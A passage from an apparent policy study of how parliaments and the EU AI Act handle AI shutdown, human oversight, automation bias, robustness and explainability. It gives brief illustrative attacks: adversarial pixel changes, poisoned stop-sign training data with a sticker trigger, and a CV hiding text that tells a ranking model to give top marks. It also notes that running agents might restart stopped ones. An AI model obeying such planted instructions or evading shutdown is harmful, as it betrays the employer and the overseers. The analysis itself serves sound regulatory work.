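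A different problem arises when an employer uses, for example, a thousand agents that run on the same model and pass tasks to one another. Separate stop buttons would be useless in an emergency, because nobody could press them all in time and an agent that is still running might restart one that an overseer has stopped. Article 14 works here only if "the system" means all the agents together. That is the sensible reading, though this is not explicit in the text. "A safe state" also becomes harder to define, because an agent stopped while moving a set of records may leave some duplicated and others missing.

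SB 1047's definition suits this case better, because stopping a model stops every agent that runs on it, provided the developer controls the computers. But that includes everyone else's agents, even any that help run a hospital or a power grid. This explains both the clause on critical infrastructure and Daylami's complaint about harmless products.

None of the three texts sets a time limit. SB 1047 required only that a developer be able to act "promptly". A fixed limit, such as 30 seconds from a halt order to the end of a model's output, would let an inspector check compliance with a shutdown duty by timing the shutdown.

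Even a limit like that would leave gaps. Stopping a model's output does not stop anything the model has already started, such as a program on another computer. The limit would also apply only from the moment someone gave the order, so it would not cover the time needed to notice that something was wrong. A thousand agents each taking one action every five seconds would take 6,000 more actions in the 30 seconds between the order and the stop. An hour's delay in noticing the problem would add 720,000.

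### What counts as human control

That delay depends on the people watching the system, a difficulty committees had heard about well before the AI Act. On 24 May 2016, Tania Mathias told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Ministry of Defence promised to keep British weapons under "human control". The campaign group Article 36 wanted "meaningful human control". Mathias asked Richard Moyes what the word "meaningful" added.

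Moyes said that human control of a complicated system is not self-evident. He described three weapons, each started by a person, that give that person progressively less say over what they hit. With the first, the person chooses a specific object and the weapon strikes it. With the second, the person specifies a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes whatever matches. The third has a broad list of target types and operates over a wide area for a long time, so the commander who launches it cannot predict where it will use force.

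He then said control depends on how reliable, predictable and transparent the technology is, what the commander knows about the area, and who is accountable for the result. He called "meaningful human control" "a political policy device" intended to get governments discussing where to set the threshold, and said the UK had been a little reluctant to join in.

Moyes's explanation also applies well to civilian systems. An official who reads one benefit claim and accepts the computer's advice on it is like the commander who picks a single target. An official who approves a rule and lets the computer apply it to 50,000 claims is more like the commander who launches the last weapon. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but Article 14 reflects several of the same concerns, though there is no sign that the drafters took them from Moyes. It requires suppliers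 to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and overrule it, and it requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy and the context of use.

Michael Osborne raised a related problem when the chair asked him to define AI, in the session recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that a definition should stop people escaping the rules by putting a person into the process, and warned against "a human dummy rubber-stamping decisions made by an AI". If a law applied only to fully automated decisions, a company could avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve".

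EU data protection law had this weakness because it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly corrected this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

A few minutes after Osborne's warning, Graham Stringer asked him whether AI could help decide which prisoners should get early parole. Osborne said that a person should supervise the decisions and check the algorithm for illegal bias. He didn't say how to keep that supervisor from becoming a dummy, and Stringer moved on to another subject. A parole officer may sincerely try to check the computer's advice and still approve nearly all of it.

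### Automation bias

Psychologists call this tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias. People accept wrong advice or miss problems the machine did not flag. The AI Act is unusual in putting the term into law. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. This duty also predates the 2022 hearing. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* notes that it was in the Commission's original draft.

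Legislators kept the technical meaning of automation bias but attached a weak duty to it, which a supplier might meet by putting a warning in the manual. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the emphasis on suppliers, because over-reliance also depends on the setting where people use a system, and suppliers do not control that. For example, a clerk with 20 seconds for each case is likely to defer to the computer however good the manual is. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that the organisations using these systems should share responsibility.

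Experiments suggest that being aware of automation bias does little on its own to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with advice presented as coming from an AI system. The advice was right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the advice was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes may be even harder for a radiologist to catch.

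Training did not remove the effect in a small trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically, so they knew far more about the risk than a warning in a manual would tell them. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

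Article 14's two-person check on biometric matches is stronger because it requires people to do something. The two people must check each match separately, and the value of the second check depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. If the same lookalike faces deceive both of them, the figure could be as high as 30%, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Police and border authorities may be exempt, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

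*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. An overseer is therefore most likely to improve decisions on tasks that people still do better than machines, and there are fewer of those each year. An overseer can also take responsibility, hear an appeal or press the stop button, but all of these depend on noticing when something has gone wrong.

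Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to check whether the overseers catch mistakes. Organisations could measure how often they do. Airports already test security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how many they spot. An employer or a parole board could similarly add known errors to a system's recommendations.

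## Robustness, verification and validation

Computer scientists call a system robust if it keeps working properly when conditions change. A robust system leaves its overseer fewer mistakes to catch. Robustness has entered legislation more smoothly than interruptibility. Congress listed it in a law that took effect in January 2021, and the EU has made it a duty for suppliers of high-risk systems. Its familiarity probably helped, since engineers have long had to show that bridges stand up to wind and that brakes work in the rain. But nobody can build a system that is robust to everything, so a requirement for robustness means little until someone decides which changes a system must withstand and how well it must still perform.

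### What a robust system withstands

The most common threat is unfamiliar data. A system learns from examples, and its test results usually hold only for similar cases. A system trained to spot pedestrians in Californian sunshine may miss them in Norwegian snow. Researchers call this distribution shift, and the drift in the earlier hospital example was a gradual case of it.

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a system go wrong, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. For example, a simple image classifier might multiply each of 3,000 brightness values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can lower the total by 3,000 × 0.01 × 8 = 240 by changing every value by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that reduces the total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving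 the total by only about 4, so a system that copes well with noise can still be vulnerable to an attacker.

Real networks are more complicated but can fail just as badly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% correctly. When an attacker could change each brightness value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 3.5%. Training a network on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 87.3%.

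An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the data a system learns from. For example, someone might add a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and label each photograph "speed limit". The trained system may read ordinary stop signs perfectly and pass its tests, but misread a stop sign that has the sticker.

A reliable system does its job consistently under normal conditions and keeps working despite everyday faults, such as a dirty camera lens. The repeatability that Stephen Metcalfe asked about in 2023 is part of reliability.

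Robustness overlaps with security but is not the same. Someone can attack a car by putting a misleading sticker on a road sign, without breaking into the car's computer, so a firewall wouldn't prevent the attack. Snow can also make the car fail, without any attacker.

Witnesses have also used "robust" more loosely. At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's session on 24 May 2016, Philip Nelson called aviation accident investigation "a very robust process", meaning a thorough one. Owen Cotton-Barratt advised members to make rules that would "remain robust to possibly quite radical improvements" in AI. His use is closer to the technical sense because he specified what the rules had to withstand, but he was describing laws rather than machines. Michael Osborne used the word in 2023 when discussing AI systems under attack.

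### Checking a system that learns

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written account of what it should do, while validation checks that the specification is what people wanted. For example, a driverless car's specification might require it to brake for anything its camera system labels a pedestrian. Engineers could verify the car by showing that the label always triggers the brakes. But if the camera system labels a wheelchair user as a bicycle, the car could meet its specification and still hit the person, a fault that only validation would reveal.

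Engineers can sometimes use mathematical proof as well as testing to check conventional software. They may prove a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, such as two trains entering the same stretch of track. They may also prove a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting train getting a green signal.

Learned systems are harder to verify because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, exactly what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers can prove narrower claims, for example that changing each brightness value in a particular photograph by up to 8 would not alter a network's answer. Such a proof covers every attack within that limit, but not other photographs or the effects of snow, which changes many values by far more than 8. It also applies only to the version the researchers examined, and a system that keeps learning may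 behave differently a week later.

Jim Dowd raised this difficulty at the May 2016 session. Nelson had just said that people could "verify and validate" the technology, and pointed to low accident rates in trials of driverless cars. Dowd wanted "a much firmer base than that". He asked how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended, which is a question about validation. Stephen Muggleton called for a testing method that would show precisely where a system had failed, so that people could retrain it. But retraining can spoil behaviour that was correct before, so someone has to retest the whole system.

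Dowd then said that even static software is rarely free of faults, and asked how anyone could provide adequate safeguards for systems that keep changing. Nick Jennings replied that engineers could now check safety and liveness properties for most static systems if they invested in the tools. For adaptive systems, he said, scientists did "not really know how to do" this in general, and basic research was needed.

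Dowd had used the technical terms correctly and identified what makes the problem so hard. A man who had recently been a government chief scientific adviser responded with a frank admission. Nelson agreed with Jennings but called the difficulty "the black box problem", which is a different problem because it concerns whether a system can be interpreted rather than whether it changes.

Dowd also asked who should devise standards for verification and validation. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said public bodies generally would, though private organisations sometimes wrote the first version. Nelson mentioned a new British standard on robotics, which he said he did not know well. He probably meant BS 8611, a guide to the ethical hazards of robots, which could not provide the general method that Jennings had just said was missing.

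### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Six months later, senators received a fuller account in writing from Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. His testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), has a passage on "safety and robustness in the open world". He used "open world" to mean the world outside the laboratory, where a system meets "unknown unknowns", situations that its designers never modelled.

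Horvitz described verifying a system through analysis in advance and monitoring while it runs. He wrote that some methods could keep the probability of failure below a chosen level if the assumptions about the world held. This is a serious limitation because unfamiliar data breaks such assumptions. In discussing cybersecurity, he warned of "machine learning attacks" in which someone injects false or biased examples into training data. Senators therefore had a description of data poisoning more than four years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

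Moore (2016), the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same point as Jennings, writing that traditional verification methods were "not fully applicable to systems that learn and continually improve". He asked for investment in new methods and in test beds (controlled settings for trying systems out). He also cited White House reports from the previous month, so at least some of this advice was already in government documents.

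Greg Brockman of OpenAI recommended measuring AI progress with contests that captured more of the world's complexity. Researchers had often scored AI systems on a fixed set of examples, but a system that acts in the world also changes its surroundings. He gave the example of driverless-car races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best car completed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished an urban course. Such contests measure progress well, but winning one shows only that a car can handle the conditions the organisers chose.

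The senators' views on this are harder to determine. *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, a summary by the Computing Research Association (CRA), reports that the chair, Ted Cruz, brought up Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films, and that senators worried about foreign competition. It mentions no questions from senators about robustness, though it may have omitted some. The main recommendation it reports is federal funding for basic research, which would benefit the association's members, who include university computing departments.

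### From the House hearings to the 2020 Act

The House Science Committee was closer to legislating. Two of its subcommittees held a hearing on 26 June 2018, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018). Barbara Comstock, one of the chairs, opened the hearing by announcing that she would introduce a bill that day. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to support the development of AI.

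The U.S. House of Representatives transcript shows that when Brockman testified again, Gary Palmer of Alabama asked him about AI and crime, and Brockman gave a clear explanation of adversarial examples. He said researchers could print a patch that made a computer-vision system detect whatever they chose, and someone could stick one on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Palmer then moved on to the military use of AI in space. Bill Foster, a former particle physicist from Illinois, had paid closer attention to the written evidence. He had followed a reference in Brockman's statement to a report on malicious uses of AI and stayed up "way too late" reading it, and he told the hearing that "it is real".

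Jerry McNerney of California asked whether AI needed its own agency and how to measure progress in the field. Brockman thought existing agencies were enough and was encouraged to hear talk of "giving NIST a remit". Comstock had announced her bill before he spoke, so his testimony that day cannot have led to it.

Exactly a year later the full committee heard from Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he described adversarial examples and then a failure that occurred without an attacker. When researchers added an elephant to a picture of a room, an image-recognition system began to misidentify other objects in the picture. Clark used this to show how brittle such systems are in contexts they were not built for. He expected technical faults of this kind to be easier to fix than the social problems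 of who uses AI and on whom.

At the same hearing, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, said her tests of an Amazon product had found error rates of 0% for white men and 31% for women of colour. She presented these figures as evidence of bias, but they also illustrate distribution shift. On a test set with nine white men for every woman of colour, the overall error rate would be 3.1%. With equal numbers of each, the same software would have an error rate of 15.5%. A product can therefore look robust on average when it works badly for people who are rare in the test set.

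Brian Babin of Texas asked where government and industry could work together. Clark proposed "robustness, predictability, and broadly, safety", saying both would want to know whether an image classifier was safe and served people effectively. Babin replied "Excellent" and asked what would happen if another country came to dominate AI. McNerney returned to Clark's proposal and said it sounded like a good idea for NIST to create standards. Clark said government could bring together existing research on bias and similar problems and create sets of tests to serve as loose standards.

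Some of the vocabulary was in use before the witnesses spoke. Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, referred in his prepared statement to standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy AI technologies". Nearly the same words appear in an executive order of February 2019. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) quotes the order in a note on NIST's duties.

At the 2019 hearing, Jim Baird of Indiana promised bipartisan legislation. In March 2020 Lucas, McNerney, the committee's chair Eddie Bernice Johnson and three colleagues introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. The US Congress enacted a version of it as part of the annual defence bill. The final provisions on NIST also drew on Senate bills, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

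The U.S. Code now allows NIST's director to support research and voluntary standards on "safety and robustness", including verification, validation and the ability of AI systems "to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". Congress thus kept the technical meaning of robustness, which covers failures both with and without an attacker. The text doesn't mention data poisoning, though another item covers the security of training data.

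In a separate subsection, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions for "aspects of trustworthiness". The subsection lists twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. The list mixes properties of a system, such as robustness, with ways of checking for them, such as verification, and includes a fault, bias.

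The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, treats robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, and discusses adversarial examples and data poisoning mainly under security. In 2022 Congress also authorized NIST to set up test beds for studying failures and attacks, much as Moore had suggested in 2016.

The American provisions are therefore technically sound but weak, because a company can ignore NIST's framework without breaking the 2020 Act. *Addressing the Vectors for Attack on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a law paper about healthcare, found few mandatory federal standards for AI development and criticised executive orders for not specifying which cybersecurity practices developers should follow. A draft bill on U.S. Representative Ted Lieu's website would amend the 2020 Act to define AI red teaming as structured testing with adversarial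 methods.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU made robustness a binding requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. To be robust, they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Suppliers may achieve this partly through backup or fail-safe plans.

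The article covers attacks separately, under cybersecurity. A paraphrase by Securiti, a data-security company, lists "data poisoning", "model poisoning" of components already trained by somebody else, "adversarial examples" and attacks on confidentiality. Suppliers must include measures against these where appropriate. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already named data poisoning and adversarial examples, so neither term can have come from the European Parliament's hearing in March 2022. Negotiators later added model poisoning, a useful change because many companies now build products on other companies' models.

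| Threat | US National AI Initiative Act | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar data | "Unexpected inputs" | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings |
| Adversarial inputs | "Adversarial attacks", under robustness | Named, under cybersecurity |
| Poisoned training data | Not named, but training data should be secure | Named, under cybersecurity |
| Everyday unreliability | Assurance, verification and validation | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |
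| Legal force | Voluntary standards | Binding on suppliers from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to adversarial inputs as part of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck interpret the Act's "robustness" more narrowly, as covering failures without an attacker, and its "cybersecurity" as covering failures caused by deliberate attacks. They argue that several terms in Article 15 of the Act need clarifying.

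The division could leave adversarial inputs without an official benchmark. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity there. A reference to other relevant performance measures may cover attacks, but a narrow reading would exclude them.

The wording, which describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", also fits newer attacks poorly. For example, an employer might use a language model to rank job applicants, and one applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to give it top marks. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction, as its developer trained it to do. A regulator should still treat this as a mistake, because the employer wanted a fair ranking, but the supplier can only test for it after specifying whose instructions the model should follow.

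### What Article 15 leaves to standards

The article specifies no scores, and Madry's two networks show why setting one is difficult. The ordinary network does better on untouched photographs and much worse on attacked ones, so it is more accurate overall unless attackers alter more than about 16% of the images. It is the sensible choice for sorting holiday photographs, but the other network may be better for a border-control camera, because the people it is most important to recognise have the most reason to deceive it. Both suppliers could argue that their level of robustness was "appropriate". Somebody has to decide which attacks to test, how strong they should be and what counts as a pass.

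In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to do this work by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. Even if the standards are ready by then, suppliers of stand-alone systems will have only about a year to apply them before the duties take effect.

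A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, but only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Suppliers can also show compliance in other ways, but without a standard they have to justify their own choice of tests and scores.

Article 15 adds a duty to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use, the kind Dowd asked about. These loops occur when a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, a policing system that sends more patrols to one district will record more offences there and may then recommend still more patrols. In 2019, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, told the House committee about a study of police departments under investigation or oversight for corrupt or racially biased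 practices. In at least nine places, such departments were also using predictive policing systems. Even without an attacker, their data could mislead a system as badly as poisoned data.

Under another provision of the AI Act, a supplier doesn't need a new assessment for changes caused by learning if it planned and documented them at the first assessment. This works for a system that adjusts a few numbers each month within fixed limits. It helps little when the supplier cannot predict the system's future behaviour, and Jennings told Dowd that nobody knew how to verify such systems in general.

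## Explaining what a model does: transparency, explainability and the black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Most black boxes in AI are neural networks, which learn thousands or billions of numerical weights from examples. Nobody decides what any single weight should mean. Legislators have usually responded by calling for transparency, a word they have used for four things: open code, a reason for a particular decision, an understanding of a system's internal workings, and notice that a machine is involved.

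### A refused loan

Suppose a bank starts every loan applicant on 500 points. It adds 3 points for each £1,000 of income, then subtracts 8 for each £1,000 of card debt and 15 for each change of address in the past two years. It lends to anyone who finishes with at least 500. An applicant who earns £28,000, owes £9,000 and has moved twice scores 500 + 84 − 72 − 30 = 482, so the bank turns her down.

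The bank could tell her what would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. She would have got the loan if her debt had been £6,750, if her income had been £34,000, or if she had not moved house. All three statements are true, so the bank can choose which one to send, and it may prefer not to mention the addresses.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has a million weights. The bank can still produce counterfactuals by running her application again with different figures, even if nobody there understands the network. Publishing the code and weights would help her much less, because she wouldn't know which of the million numbers mattered. The bank's engineers might work out exactly how the network treats people who move often, but keep that secret. Or the bank might add to its letter that a computer made the decision. She might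 then want to speak to a person, but she wouldn't know what to say.

Researchers commonly use "explainability" for giving a usable reason and "interpretability" for understanding the internal workings. Witnesses have been less consistent.

### AlphaGo and "meaningful transparency"

In its 2016 report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, to introduce the problem of explaining what a model does. AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March, and one of its moves was so unusual that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. The committee wrote that AlphaGo could not express why it made the move and that people could not fully work out the reasons for it.

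The example shows that having access to a system can explain little about what it does. DeepMind's engineers had all of AlphaGo's code and could look up its calculations, including an estimate that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 games. But a Go teacher could not have used any of this to explain to a pupil the reason for the move.

The committee thought this did not matter in a game but would matter in finance or in medicine, where a patient might want a clear justification from a human. It reported that several witnesses supported "meaningful transparency", Owen Cotton-Barratt's phrase. The witnesses were asking for different things, however. Cotton-Barratt wanted transparent decision-making processes. Dave Coplin of Microsoft wanted to see the pattern or rules behind an outcome. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to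 examine the logic of a decision that had turned out "disastrously wrong". A device like a flight recorder might largely satisfy Winfield without showing Coplin any rules. The committee linked the two men's statements with the word "similarly" and did not say which kind of transparency it wanted.

The issue of telling people that they are dealing with a machine came up almost by accident. On 28 June 2016 Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people using pop-up chat on websites often mistake a chatbot for a person. He meant this as an example of how far the technology had come. No member treated it as a problem, and the discussion moved on to jobs and the benefits of AI.

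### The Lords committee's distinction

The House of Lords committee on AI did more to clarify the vocabulary. In its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, it observed that witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. It called the whole subject "intelligibility" and identified two approaches to it. Technical transparency allows experts to understand how a system is put together, for instance by reading its source code. Explainability means building a system that can explain the information and logic behind its decisions.

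The committee recognised that source code may not reveal why a system reached a particular decision, because it does not include the data that went into the system in that case. It cited Winfield, who told the UK Parliament inquiry that he was chairing work on a technical standard for transparency in autonomous systems. The statistician David Spiegelhalter said that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful, because people need information they can understand and criticise.

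Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, asked when the explanation has to be available. Anyone can explain the bank's points formula before the bank uses it. With the neural network, people may have to test it afterwards in the same circumstances to find out how it decides. Reed wanted any law on transparency to specify whether it required an explanation in advance or afterwards. He thought that demanding explanations in advance for every decision could limit innovation, but that transparency should be compulsory where fundamental rights were at risk.

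Some witnesses thought testing could take the place of explanation. A group from the University of Edinburgh called decisions made by deep learning "completely unintelligible" and proposed licensing critical systems only if they passed standardised tests, regardless of how they worked internally. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia said that people relied every day on systems too complex to understand as a whole, and could test them piece by piece.

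The committee took a stricter view, concluding that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of neural networks. The committee also wanted regulators in certain safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate.

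The peers understood the technical distinction well, but their standard is hard to apply because a "full" explanation may not be a "satisfactory" one. A full account of the million-weight network would satisfy no applicant. One sentence about an applicant's card debt might satisfy her, but it would be far from full.

### The "right to explanation"

Both committees thought EU law was about to help. The Commons report of 2016 said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018, would create a "right to explanation" for people subject to automated decisions. It gave no source for this, but the sentence is nearly identical to one in the abstract of a paper that two Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, had posted that June. They had written that the law would "effectively" create the right, a qualification the report left out.

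Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, allows people to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation. That word appears in a non-binding recital. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted such a right in the operative text and had not got it.

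Wachter also testified to the Lords committee, which called her one of Europe's leading experts on the subject. Its report nevertheless describes Article 22 as giving people the right to ask how a decision was reached. It then quotes her praise for the UK's Data Protection Bill as evidence that the bill went further towards a right to an explanation. She had praised the bill for letting people learn the outcome and ask for the decision to be reconsidered or made without an algorithm. None of these is an explanation, so the committee misread her evidence on this point.

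The legal argument then shifted to Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern what a company must tell people before any decision is made. According to *Right to explanation*, an analysis on a blog about AI law, some have inferred from this that a general description of the system must be enough under Article 15 too. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. A general account of credit scoring, for example, would not tell someone refused credit what to contest.

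The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the court on the case, had found "a genuine right to an explanation". AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, compares his reasoning to Selbst and Powles's.

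The judges agreed that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The press release suggests a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets*, neither is a detailed description of every step.

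*What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI and automated decisions* (Data Protection Report, 2025) points out that it is still unclear how a black box can meet this standard. A bank that only reruns its network with different figures can see which changes alter the answer, but may not learn what principles the network applies. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Data Protection Report questions whether regulators and courts have the technical expertise to do this.

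The ruling does not bind British courts. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations must give people information about significant decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement" and let them contest the result. That wording partly fixes a weakness in rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions. Michael Veale of University College London had pointed out this weakness to the Lords, saying that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. In the United States, lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before any committee heard testimony about neural networks.

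### Black boxes in the Commons, 2023 and 2024

In October 2020 the briefing *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) warned that a complete explanation might be impossible for some systems. MPs returned to the problem on 25 January 2023. Michael Osborne was listing safeguards for the use of AI in parole decisions and had just said "some explanatory framework" when his video link froze, and nobody asked him to finish the sentence when he reconnected.

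Later in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's session, Tracey Crouch asked Michael Cohen whether a black box was the same as superhuman AI. He said they differed in theory, though many researchers expected the most capable models to be black boxes. He was right to separate them, since the bank's network is a black box with no superhuman abilities. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played better than any person but relied largely on rules its engineers had written and could read.

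Crouch then asked how anyone can regulate black boxes. Cohen said that rules were less likely to succeed if they depended on looking inside a model to see what it is thinking. He recommended regulating the design of the algorithms that produce the models instead. Katherine Fletcher asked whether he meant setting "the rules of the game" for the program, and he said he did.

Metcalfe agreed that it was very difficult to build explainability into a black box, "because it is a mystery". He suggested repeatability or predictability instead, though Cohen thought repeatability was of little use against a catastrophe.

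Repeatability is also a poor substitute for an explanation in ordinary cases. The bank's network will refuse an applicant every time she submits the same figures, but she still won't know why. Predictability is a much stricter requirement, because anyone who could reliably predict the network's answer for a new applicant would already understand a good deal about it. Metcalfe mentioned both, but when he returned to the subject he asked only about repeatability.

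A month later the committee heard from Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, who called the idea that future systems would inevitably be black boxes "a counsel of despair". He said society should demand more explicable systems. Adrian Joseph of BT compared AI to the human brain, "the ultimate black box". Both remarks appear in the committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023). The report treats black boxes and open-source code as separate challenges, which the 2016 report did not do.

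The interim report also states that the better an AI model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. This claim comes from a law firm's written evidence and is disputed. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for structured records such as credit histories, models that people can read often perform as well as black boxes. If that is true of the bank's data, the bank has little excuse for using the network. The claim is much more convincing for images and language, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large neural network.

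The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (formerly the Science and Technology Committee) did not follow Shadbolt in its final report, published in May 2024. Its headline conclusion was that people should accept that some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and focus "instead" on checking their outputs. In a milder detailed recommendation, the committee asked regulators to prioritise testing outputs while also trying to establish how models arrived at them. Even so, this is close to what the Edinburgh researchers had proposed in 2017, and far from the Lords committee's wish to hold back systems that could not explain themselves.

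Testing outputs works well when someone can later find out whether an output was right. The bank learns whether a customer repays only if it lends to her, so a test could show that the network's approvals are sound and still reveal little about its refusals. The committee also wanted trained humans to review and verify algorithmic decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment, and the people affected to be able to challenge them. Reviewing or challenging a decision is hard without a reason for it, and the committee warned that a human in the loop might be "unequal to the power and complexity of the AI model".

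### Article 13 and Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, so in the loan example Article 13 helps the bank, not the applicant. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help to explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system has no such features may have nothing to describe.

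Interpreting an output also requires less than understanding how the system produced it. A bank can correctly interpret a score of 482 if it knows that about one in eight people with that score fail to repay, even if it doesn't know how the network works. Article 13 therefore covers only part of what researchers mean by interpretability. The Commission's proposal, which predates the March 2022 hearing, already contained the requirement in nearly the same words.

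Article 86, which the European Parliament added to its negotiating position in 2023, gives people such as the applicant their own right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the right covers the case that worried Veale, where an official decides with a computer's advice. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and *Right to explanation* concludes that the GDPR leaves it limited scope.

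| Kind of transparency | EU rule | What the refused applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
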